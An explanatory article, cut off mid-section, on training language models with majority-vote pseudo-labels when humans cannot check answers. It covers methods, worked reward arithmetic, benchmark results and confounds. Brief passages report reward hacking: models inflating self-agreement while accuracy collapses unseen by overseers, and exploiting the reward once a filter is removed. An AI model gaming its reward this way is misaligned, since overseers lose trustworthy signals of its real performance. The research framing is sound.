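# Training a model on its own consensus answers when humans cannot check the work

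## The problem, and the idea of training on a model's majority answer

A consensus reward is a training signal for language models that needs no answer key. A developer asks a model the same question many times, finds the most common final answer, and rewards every attempt that reached it, which makes similar attempts more likely. Because the model supplies its own labels, researchers have proposed the method for questions whose answers nobody has written down, including questions too hard for people to check. But nearly all the evidence for it comes from problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers the researchers already had.

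The method is a variant of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using automatic checks of correctness. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and a program compares its final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and scores the attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at each question and scores each one relative to the rest of the group. The reference answer, whether it comes from an answer key or a trusted checker, is called the gold label.

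### Where supervision runs out

As Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, RLVR works only on data that already has labels or in fields with an automatic test of correctness. New or specialised fields may have neither, which *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as a reason for learning from a model's own signals.

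Sometimes people could check a model's work, but there is too much of it. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as a model's reasoning grows longer and its tasks take more steps. The problem is harder when people lack the ability to check the work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human supervisor could reliably judge whether the code was safe or did what the user wanted. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect this problem to worsen as models match or pass human experts in specialised fields.

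Mathematicians already face a version of this problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only about 300 of the results came in a form that a computer can verify, and researchers thought it could take people years to validate everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Later that month the company held back a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, until a committee of five physicists could satisfy itself that it was correct, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes. Mathematics still has an advantage over most fields, which have nothing like its proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check an argument step by step once someone has translated it into a formal language. Tom Hales turned to computer checking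 after referees had spent years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, and still could not certify it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

Continuing to rely on human judgement has its own problems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on human labels can imitate human mistakes, and that models trained on human approval can produce false claims that people rate highly. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a model meant to surpass people will eventually have to judge its own outputs.

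### Ten answers to one question

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a word problem. A family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses, and tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? The right answer is $108.

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so repeated attempts (samples) can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. Suppose ten samples give 108 four times, 106 three times (tipping on the main courses only), 96 twice (forgetting the appetiser) and 90 once (forgetting the tip). The majority answer is 108, because "majority" here means the most common answer, even if fewer than half the samples give it. If a developer trains the model on 108, it becomes a pseudo-label, which is a label produced by a model and used as if it were correct. The consensus reward gives 1 to the four samples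 that ended in 108 and 0 to the other six, as the gold label would.

Now let one of the four successful samples make the tipping mistake instead. The lead passes to 106.

| Measure | Meaning | 108 leads by 4 votes to 3 | 106 leads by 4 votes to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | accuracy of one sample | 40% | 30% |
| maj@10 | accuracy of the majority answer over ten samples | right | wrong |
| pass@10 | chance that at least one of ten samples is right | at least one is right | at least one is right |
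| Wrong rewards | samples whose reward differs from the one the gold label would give | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the last column, four wrong samples receive a reward and three correct ones do not. Over a set of questions, the label error rate is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is wrong, and the reward error rate is the share of samples that receive the wrong reward. The two rates can differ a great deal. If the ten samples had been scattered over many different wrong answers, a wrong majority answer with two votes would have given the wrong reward only to those two samples and any correct ones.

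The number after the @ can be any k. For this question, pass@2 is the probability that two samples drawn from the original ten include a right one, which is 1 − (6/10 × 5/9), or two thirds. More samples can only help pass@k, but they help maj@k only if the right answer is the model's most likely one. If 106 took the lead by luck, a hundred samples would probably correct it. If the model is more likely to tip on the main courses only, a hundred samples will make 106 even more likely to win. This is a systematic error, which repeated sampling does not remove because the model's most likely answer is wrong. It becomes a shared error if the model makes the same mistake on many restaurant bills, since the wrong rewards then all push the model in the same direction.

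### History: from image labels to reinforcement learning

Pseudo-labels predate large language models. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, had a few labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones. He labelled each unlabelled image with the digit the network gave the highest probability, then trained the network on that label as if it were true. With 600 labelled images, this reduced the error on test images from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee used live labels, which are recomputed at every update, whereas frozen labels are computed once from a fixed model. He also observed that the method makes the network's predictions more confident. Researchers now use the term sharpening for a similar effect in language models, in which probability moves to answers the model was already likely to give, without any new information about which are correct.

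*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses "confirmation bias" to mean an image network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which makes it more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which keeps the network's confidence down, cut this to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, the error was 32.10% even with blending. The further remedy was to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every training batch, which is not possible when a model trains on a consensus reward alone, because it has no true labels.

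Voting was first used with language models to answer questions, without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each question and returned the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B, which started at 4.1%, gained only 3.2 points. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. This hypothesis fails when the model's errors are systematic. The method also needs final answers that a program can match and count, which rules out essays and most research questions unless someone can define when two answers agree.

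Huang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM-540B, kept all those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. The model's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The researchers acknowledged that the majority answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but found that it was more often right when it had a larger share of the votes. Wrong majority answers therefore tended to contribute fewer solutions to the training data.

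Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, also used the losing answers. They trained Llama-3 8B to prefer a solution with the most popular answer over one with the least popular, and gave more weight to questions with a wide vote margin between the two. Two rounds of training raised its single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%, against 64.3% for a comparable method that used gold labels.

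In 2025, researchers began using the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, updating the labels as the model changed during training. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on a test's questions without its answers. Shafayat and colleagues independently developed a nearly identical reward, under the name self-rewarded training (SRT), and mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others. Both groups reported large gains, in some runs close to those from gold labels.

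### How researchers test the claim

Researchers can't measure accuracy on a task that nobody can check, so their experiments simulate one using questions with known answers. They hide the answers during training, then use them to score the trained model. They compare it with the original model and, usually, with a model trained on those answers. Wilson and colleagues controlled this last comparison especially closely. Both runs started from the same model and used the same questions at every step, so only the reward differed.

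The design can show that a model became more accurate without gold labels in its rewards, and how far it fell short of training with the answer key. This depends on the answers staying hidden, so it is worth checking that they did. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which tests a different way of labelling data without human help, reports results that looked "too good to be true" to the researchers, so they reran the experiment to make sure they had not accidentally trained on the labels.

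 Rerunning guards against a leak into the training data, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports doing so several times on different datasets.

Correct answers can also influence training through the experimenter's choices. Prasad and colleagues used a labelled development set to tune their settings and decide which version of the model to keep. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to choose when to stop training. Burns and colleagues, whose experiments have weaker models supervise stronger ones, held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks while they refined their methods. They noted that the labels they scored against would not exist in the situation they care about. A developer whose task can't be checked would have to make all these choices without labelled answers.

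A larger gap is that benchmark questions are ones people could answer, with definite and usually short solutions. Canavan and colleagues argue that such tidy data can make label-free methods look better than they are. In real data, something other than truth may be more salient to the model, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with a claim. Nearly all the examples may be of one kind, or some questions may have no definite answer. The team built datasets with these flaws, and none of the methods they tried did reliably well on them. They tested prompting methods and probes of a model's internal activations, but not consensus rewards, so their result is more a warning about test design than a measurement of this method. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments also use models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. To apply their results to a frontier model on an uncheckable task,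 we have to assume that its mistakes there will be spread out in much the same way, and we cannot test that assumption using benchmarks with withheld answers.

### Three questions to keep apart

The label error rate measures how often the majority answer is wrong, but it doesn't determine whether training on those answers improves the model. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet pass@1 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Accurate labels don't guarantee a gain either. If every sample already gives the same right answer, every sample gets the same reward, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

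To judge whether training helps, we also need to compare the model's pass@1 after training with its maj@k before training. If pass@1 rises only to that level, training saves computation, because the model needs one sample instead of a vote, but a developer could have had the same accuracy by voting. A rise beyond the starting maj@k is stronger evidence that the model has learned something.

The improvement may not last, because a model can raise its consensus reward by agreeing with itself more, whether or not its answers are right. The stage of training when the reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls is called collapse. In one of Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy on held-out problems rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps, then dropped sharply just as the reward jumped. The researchers could see the drop because they had the correct answers, but someone training without an answer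 key would have seen only the reward going up.

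## Turning sampled answers into a reward

Zuo and colleagues' TTRL and Shafayat and colleagues' SRT turn votes into rewards in the same way. For each question, the training program goes through these steps:

1. Sample n attempts from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each attempt.
3. Merge equivalent forms of the same answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5.
4. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label.
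5. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches it and 0 to the rest.
6. Convert each reward into an advantage, a number for how well the attempt did compared with the rest of its group.
7. Update the model so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

The updated model then answers the next batch of questions, so the labels are live.

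*SelectTTRL* (2026) gives the two formulas compactly. If aᵢ is the answer extracted from attempt i and â is the majority answer, then

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = â, and 0 otherwise

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. GRPO applies the same Aᵢ to every token (word or part of a word) in attempt i. It also clips the update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one step. The standard version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

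### A worked group of sixteen

Suppose the right answer to a probability question is 1/2. Of 16 samples, two give 1/2, two give 0.5, three give 1/3, two give 2/3 and two give 1/4. Four each give an answer that no other sample gives, and the last reaches the length limit before giving an answer. If the program compares answers as raw text, 1/3 wins with three votes. Counting 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer gives the right answer four votes, enough to win.

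The four samples that answered 1/2 get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each of the four therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the other twelve has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

These numbers depend only on f, the share of the group that gave the majority answer. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, simplify a supporter's advantage to √((1 − f)/f), which grows as the majority gets thinner. The matching expression for everyone else is −√(f/(1 − f)). For 16 samples this gives:

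| Votes for the majority answer | Each supporter, mean subtracted only | Each supporter, after division | Each other sample, after division | All supporters together, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 14 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |

Each response that gives a two-vote answer gets seven times the push of each response that gives a fourteen-vote answer. Subtracting the mean alone produces this ratio. Dividing by the standard deviation then increases the push at both ends of the table relative to the middle. For example, the push on a response in the two-vote group rises from 1.75 to 2.65 times that on a response in the eight-vote group.

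Yan and colleagues worry that two votes out of sixteen are weak evidence, so the most strongly reinforced answers are often wrong. The bottom row has the opposite danger. If fourteen samples agree on a wrong answer, a sample with the correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect exactly for ordinary rewards. When a model solves a question with probability p, GRPO weights a small improvement by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get extra weight when training uses gold labels. A consensus reward replaces p with the vote share, so some of the extra weight goes to the questions with the least reliable labels.

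A developer can leave out the division, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Shafayat and colleagues already omit it by using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sample with the mean of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO equals Dr. GRPO up to a constant factor. The choice may matter little in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 80 steps reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs with Dr. GRPO, against 52.6% with the standard version. But that experiment used ordinary RLVR, where giving a question more weight doesn't also give more weight to a wrong label.

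Under GRPO, shrinking the reward for thin majorities does not change the advantages by itself. If the four supporters above received their vote share, 0.25, instead of 1, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and cancel the change. Yan and colleagues scale rewards by vote share, but they also penalize rare, uncertain answers and withhold positive labels from weak majorities.

Another complication is that each sample helps choose the label used to score it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that depend on the other samples in the group. To maximise the group's average reward, training should give a sample's effect on the others' rewards a weight of +1. They prove that subtracting the group mean changes this weight to −1/(K − 1) in a group of K samples. Their experiments use diversity rewards, but the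 theorem covers any reward that treats the other samples symmetrically, including one based on a vote within the group. With 16 samples the weight is −1/15, so training mostly reinforces each sample for matching the majority and gives almost no weight to whether its vote helped the others match. Freezing the labels removes this complication because new samples no longer affect them.

### Choices in taking the vote

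**Number of samples.** Drawing more samples makes an answer less likely to win the vote by luck, but requires more generation. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest scattered, the right answer wins the vote about two-thirds of the time with 16 samples and five-sixths of the time with 64. Zuo and colleagues draw 64 samples for the vote but train on only 32 of them, while Shafayat and colleagues use the same 32 for both.

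Yan and colleagues ran TTRL with 64 votes, and also with 32 votes and half as many training samples. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72.8% with the larger budget and 66.9% with the smaller. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did slightly better with the smaller budget, at 85.7% against 83.4%. So a larger vote doesn't always produce a better model, even if it gives a steadier label.

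Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next tokens. If it is too low, the samples repeat one another and the group has no differences to learn from, while too high a temperature spreads the votes across many different answers. Zuo and colleagues use 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-Math and models already trained for long reasoning. They argue that the higher value helps on hard questions by encouraging exploration, but they also report that some runs with unsuitable temperatures or batch sizes failed, and that the outputs in those runs stayed highly random throughout. The best setting can change during training. Prasad and colleagues sample at 0.7, but their models become so consistent that the researchers draw eight more samples at 1.2 to find answers that lose the vote.

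**Ties.** In Zuo and colleagues' pseudocode, Python's counting function breaks a tie by returning the answer that was counted first. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the shortest answer to discourage wordiness. Always taking the shortest answer could favour the same kind of mistake on many questions. A random choice avoids this because its mistakes have no pattern. A developer can also skip tied questions, but this leaves less training data.

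**Unparseable answers.** Shafayat and colleagues count only samples with an extractable answer in the vote, and drop the question if there are none. Samples without an answer can still be used in training with a reward of 0, which is the score that *Video-Zero* (2026), a system for questions about videos, gives invalid outputs. Zuo and colleagues' pseudocode counts whatever the answer extractor returns as a vote. If the extractor returns the same blank value for every failed attempt, the blank can win, and the program will then reward the model for not answering.

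**Hard or soft voting.** The 1-or-0 reward gives 0 both to a runner-up that lost by one vote and to an answer that appeared only once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this discards information about the other answers, one of which may be right. *TTRV* (2025), which trains models that take images as well as text, instead rewards each answer by its frequency and adds a term for the model's overall certainty. In the worked group, rewarding frequency alone would change the advantage of the three samples that gave 1/3 from −0.58 to +0.55. That would help if 1/3 were right, but in this example it reinforces a wrong answer.

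Votes can also carry different weights. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses how strongly the model favoured a few options for each token as a finer signal of its confidence. Such refinements still depend on the model's own preferences, so they can't reliably expose mistakes the model makes confidently.

A vote across models can remove errors that one model makes repeatedly, if the others don't share them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) samples several variants of a model, merges symbolically equivalent answers and pools the votes. But variants of one model may well share the same errors.

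*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single model but varies the question. The model writes paraphrases, and part of the training uses one vote pooled across the answers to all of them, so a mistake triggered by a particular wording is less likely to win the vote. The full method raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four benchmarks to 61.5%, against 54.0% for TTRL. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the method also trains on each paraphrase separately. The model also has the original majority answer when it writes the paraphrases, which could bias them towards it.

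### Other uses of the same vote

Huang and colleagues (2022) use the vote only to filter the fine-tuning data. They discard solutions whose answers lose the vote, so the model never learns to avoid them.

Prasad and colleagues' method, ScPO, uses the losing solutions in preference pairs. Its loss raises the probability of the winning solution relative to the losing one, measuring both against the model from the previous round, and adds a term that directly raises the winner's probability. Each pair's weight is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples. With 16 samples, pairing a 12-vote answer with a one-vote answer would give a weight of 11/16, or 0.69, while pairing a four-vote answer with a one-vote answer would give only 0.19. GRPO does the reverse for individual samples, giving them the most weight when the majority is small. Prasad and colleagues also drop GSM8K questions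 on which the top answer has less than half the votes, so the worked group would be left out of their training data. After two rounds on GSM8K, their version of Huang and colleagues' filter reached 56.7%, about seven points below ScPO.

A consensus reward uses every sample, but it only indicates whether each attempt's final answer matched the majority. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) describes CANON, a method that tries to get more information from the vote. CANON samples 32 solutions and, from those that reached the majority answer, picks the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives this solution as a reference and computes a probability for each possible next token at every token of all 32 attempts. The model being trained sees only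 the question and the attempt so far, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Even an attempt that ended in a minority answer can show the model where it departed from the consensus solution.

The team compared these methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) without their answers, then tested it on the same problems and on AIME 2024.

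| Method | Labels | pass@1 on AMC | pass@1 on AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 66.0% | 32.5% | 0 |
| Filtering (Huang and colleagues) | majority | 66.5% | 32.5% | 1.4 |
| Preference pairs (ScPO) | majority | 66.4% | 32.9% | 1.0 |
| Consensus reward (TTRL) | majority | 70.3% | 36.7% | 8.1 |
| CANON | majority | 76.5% | 39.5% | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 60 steps | gold | 71.7% | 38.4% | 6.4 |
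| GRPO, 180 steps | gold | 79.6% | 39.7% | 19.2 |

ScPO was at a disadvantage in this test because only 12 preference pairs passed its filter. CANON's lead over TTRL is more informative, since both start from the same majority answers. To find the source of that lead, Gkountouras and colleagues varied the teacher's input. AMC accuracy was 66.6% with a placeholder instead of the solution, 69.5% with only the majority answer, and 69.9% with a consensus solution to a different problem. Most of the gain therefore came from the reasoning in the solution to the same problem. Using a solution checked against the gold answer gave only slightly better accuracy on AMC, at 76.9%, but raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from CANON's 54.6% to 62.5%.

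CANON's 76.5% is below the 83.1% that the untrained model got by voting over 32 samples. Training mainly let the model get much of the benefit of voting from a single attempt. Voting accuracy also rose, to 85.5%, but that is only two more correct answers on 83 problems.

The method is also still vulnerable when the most common answer is wrong. Across 1,493 results from three models, accuracy rose by 21.5 points where the most common answer was right but had less than half the votes, and fell by 3.0 points where it was wrong and had at least half. Only 41 results were of the second kind, but the models' most common answers were mostly right on these benchmarks. A field beyond the model's competence could have many more such cases.

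### When the model also writes the questions

All these methods need a supply of questions. Proposer–solver systems also have a model write the questions, and they use the vote to label each one and estimate its difficulty.

SeRL starts with 500 mathematics problems and has the model write more. It shows the model a few examples at a time, including some it wrote recently, so that new questions keep pace with its ability. A filter removes near-duplicates, questions that refer to images, and questions that are unusually long or short. It also controls difficulty by removing questions on which the majority share is too high or too low. The model then trains on the rest with a consensus reward. One round raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 48.6%, while training on 7,500 problems with gold labels gave 49.7%. SeRL reached 52.6% after three rounds, but the gold-label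 run had only one. When Fang and colleagues removed the difficulty filter, the model learned to exploit the reward.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with no questions. It trains two copies of a model in turn, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of samples that give the majority answer, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. This reward is highest when half the samples agree and falls to zero when they all do. The Challenger then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these with GRPO, using the majority answers as labels. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics benchmarks by about 6.5 points,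 although scores eventually fell when training continued.

A split vote can mean that a question is just hard enough to be useful, or that it is ambiguous or has no answer. The Challenger earns the same reward in each case. The filter removes some bad questions, and without it the average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 47.4% and the average general reasoning score from 31.2% to 26.7%. But it also removes the near-unanimous questions, whose labels are the most likely to be right. The remaining questions have no gold labels held back for checking, so researchers would need another way to solve them to find out how many of the majority answers are wrong.

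## Measuring the gain and ruling out other causes

The best-known gains come from Zuo and colleagues, who trained and scored each model on the same questions, one benchmark at a time. Someone with a batch of unsolved problems could use the method this way, but the scores don't measure how well the model would do on new problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the model trained on them 80 times. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about four of them per attempt before training and about twelve afterward.

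This table gives pass@1 before and after training for some of their models, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
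| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

The gains are much smaller on GPQA, the only benchmark here outside mathematics. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as a copy that Zuo and colleagues rewarded for matching the real test answers. The accuracy of the model's majority answer over 64 samples (maj@64) also rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, as Wilson and colleagues note. Training on one benchmark raised the model's scores on the others too, so it wasn't only fitting the questions it trained on.

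Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on one of three datasets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, or 17,398 harder problems from DAPO. They then tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. When the model trained on MATH or the older AIME problems, its best score with a consensus reward matched its best score with gold labels, within statistical error. On DAPO, consensus training reached about 75% of the final score from training with gold labels before accuracy fell. In all three cases, the consensus-trained model's peak accuracy was roughly twice its starting accuracy, but finding that peak required labelled questions.

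In another comparison, from *Co-rewarding* (2025), gold labels did slightly better. When trained on MATH with gold labels, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on six of eight tests and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on seven of eight, always by less than five points.

### Where the gains don't appear

Most of these results come from Qwen models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, comparing gold rewards with consensus rewards (majority voting) on 1,024 training questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining, improved with consensus rewards, and only on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B gained temporarily on science but collapsed after 500 steps.

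The choice of questions should have helped the method. Rahman and colleagues used gold labels to keep only questions that the model got right in at least one and at most fifteen of sixteen attempts. This removed the questions that the model got wrong every time, which a developer without gold labels could not have identified.

Rahman and colleagues then got the consensus reward to work on Llama-3.2-3B by first training the base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. So the failure wasn't inherent to Llama. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning didn't produce the same gains. But the worked solutions had all passed a check for correct final answers, so the "label-free" stage relied on an earlier stage that used labels.

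There is less evidence from programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards computed from a model's own outputs. Wilson and colleagues cite it as a case in which training can help at first and then collapse.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reran TTRL on ten models. The Qwen models improved consistently, while the Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the 15-point gain on MATH-500 that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Such results are sensitive to prompts and training settings, which may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have identified the cause.

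### What else could raise the score

The gain may come from the model learning to present its answers properly. An attempt that runs on until it hits the length limit, or puts its answer where the program can't find it, usually can't match the majority answer and so gets no reward. A consensus reward therefore also rewards good format, and a model that started out with bad format can gain a lot just by fixing it.

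In Zuo and colleagues' results on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began with an accuracy of 25.9% and wrote an average of 2,339 tokens per attempt, against a limit of 3,072. After training, its accuracy was 71.2% and its average length was 624 tokens. Many of the earlier attempts probably never came to a proper end, since it seems unlikely that the model couldn't solve three quarters of the easiest problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 40% of this model's answers on MATH-500 were repetitive, compared with about 2% for a Llama model.

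In the same work, adding a single worked example to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's base models did much worse when the question was wrapped in the official chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the accuracy it already had without the template.

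Another possibility is contamination, meaning the test questions were in the model's pretraining data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

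AMC and AIME 2024 also showed signs of contamination, with 42% and 20% of problems completed from the same fraction of the text. This affects both main positive results, since Zuo and colleagues used all three benchmarks and Shafayat and colleagues used two of them. Contamination can also improve the pseudo-labels, because a right answer the model half remembers is more likely to win the vote.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They don't report testing an ordinary consensus reward, so we can't tell from this experiment how well one would work on such problems.

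### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Rewards unrelated to correctness gave the strangest results. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of problems with five rewards, keeping everything else the same. For the majority reward, they fixed the labels before training, using 64 samples per question. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| An attempt earns a reward if... | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
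|---|---|---|
| it matches the gold label | +28.8 points | +29.1 points |
| it matches the majority answer | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| it matches a majority answer marked wrong by the answer key | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +15.6 | +21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | +22.0 | +13.8 |

A coin toss produced a gain of 21.4 points and deliberately wrong labels produced 24.1, so the 27.1-point gain from majority voting is weaker evidence that the labels are good than it seems on its own. Some of the "wrong" labels may have been correct, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a study in which 16.4% of labels built in a similar way were correct.

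A random reward should have no effect on average, because GRPO's advantages average out to zero and the upward and downward pushes on any token should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. If clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability upwards once it has risen by 20% in one step, a token with probability 0.01 hits the limit at 0.012, and from then on only the downward pushes count. A token with probability 0.9 would hit the limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so it keeps all its upward pushes. Over many updates this favours tokens that were likely to begin with, and the model does more of what it already tended to do. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

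Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, it did so in 65% of its attempts at MATH-500, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of attempts with code to 95.6%. To test whether this could explain the gain, Shao and colleagues made the original model begin each answer by saying it would use Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so encouraging code helps only some models.

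Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that these rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and finds gains outside the Qwen family as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the prompt more. In its experiments, an OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens responded very differently depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction.

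Whichever account is right, a reward that contains no information about the answers can produce a large gain on a familiar benchmark, so we don't need to settle this to judge a consensus reward.

### Controls for a consensus reward

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a diagnostic control, and Gupta and Joshi include several of the following checks in a proposed standard for reporting results. A convincing test of a consensus reward would have all five:

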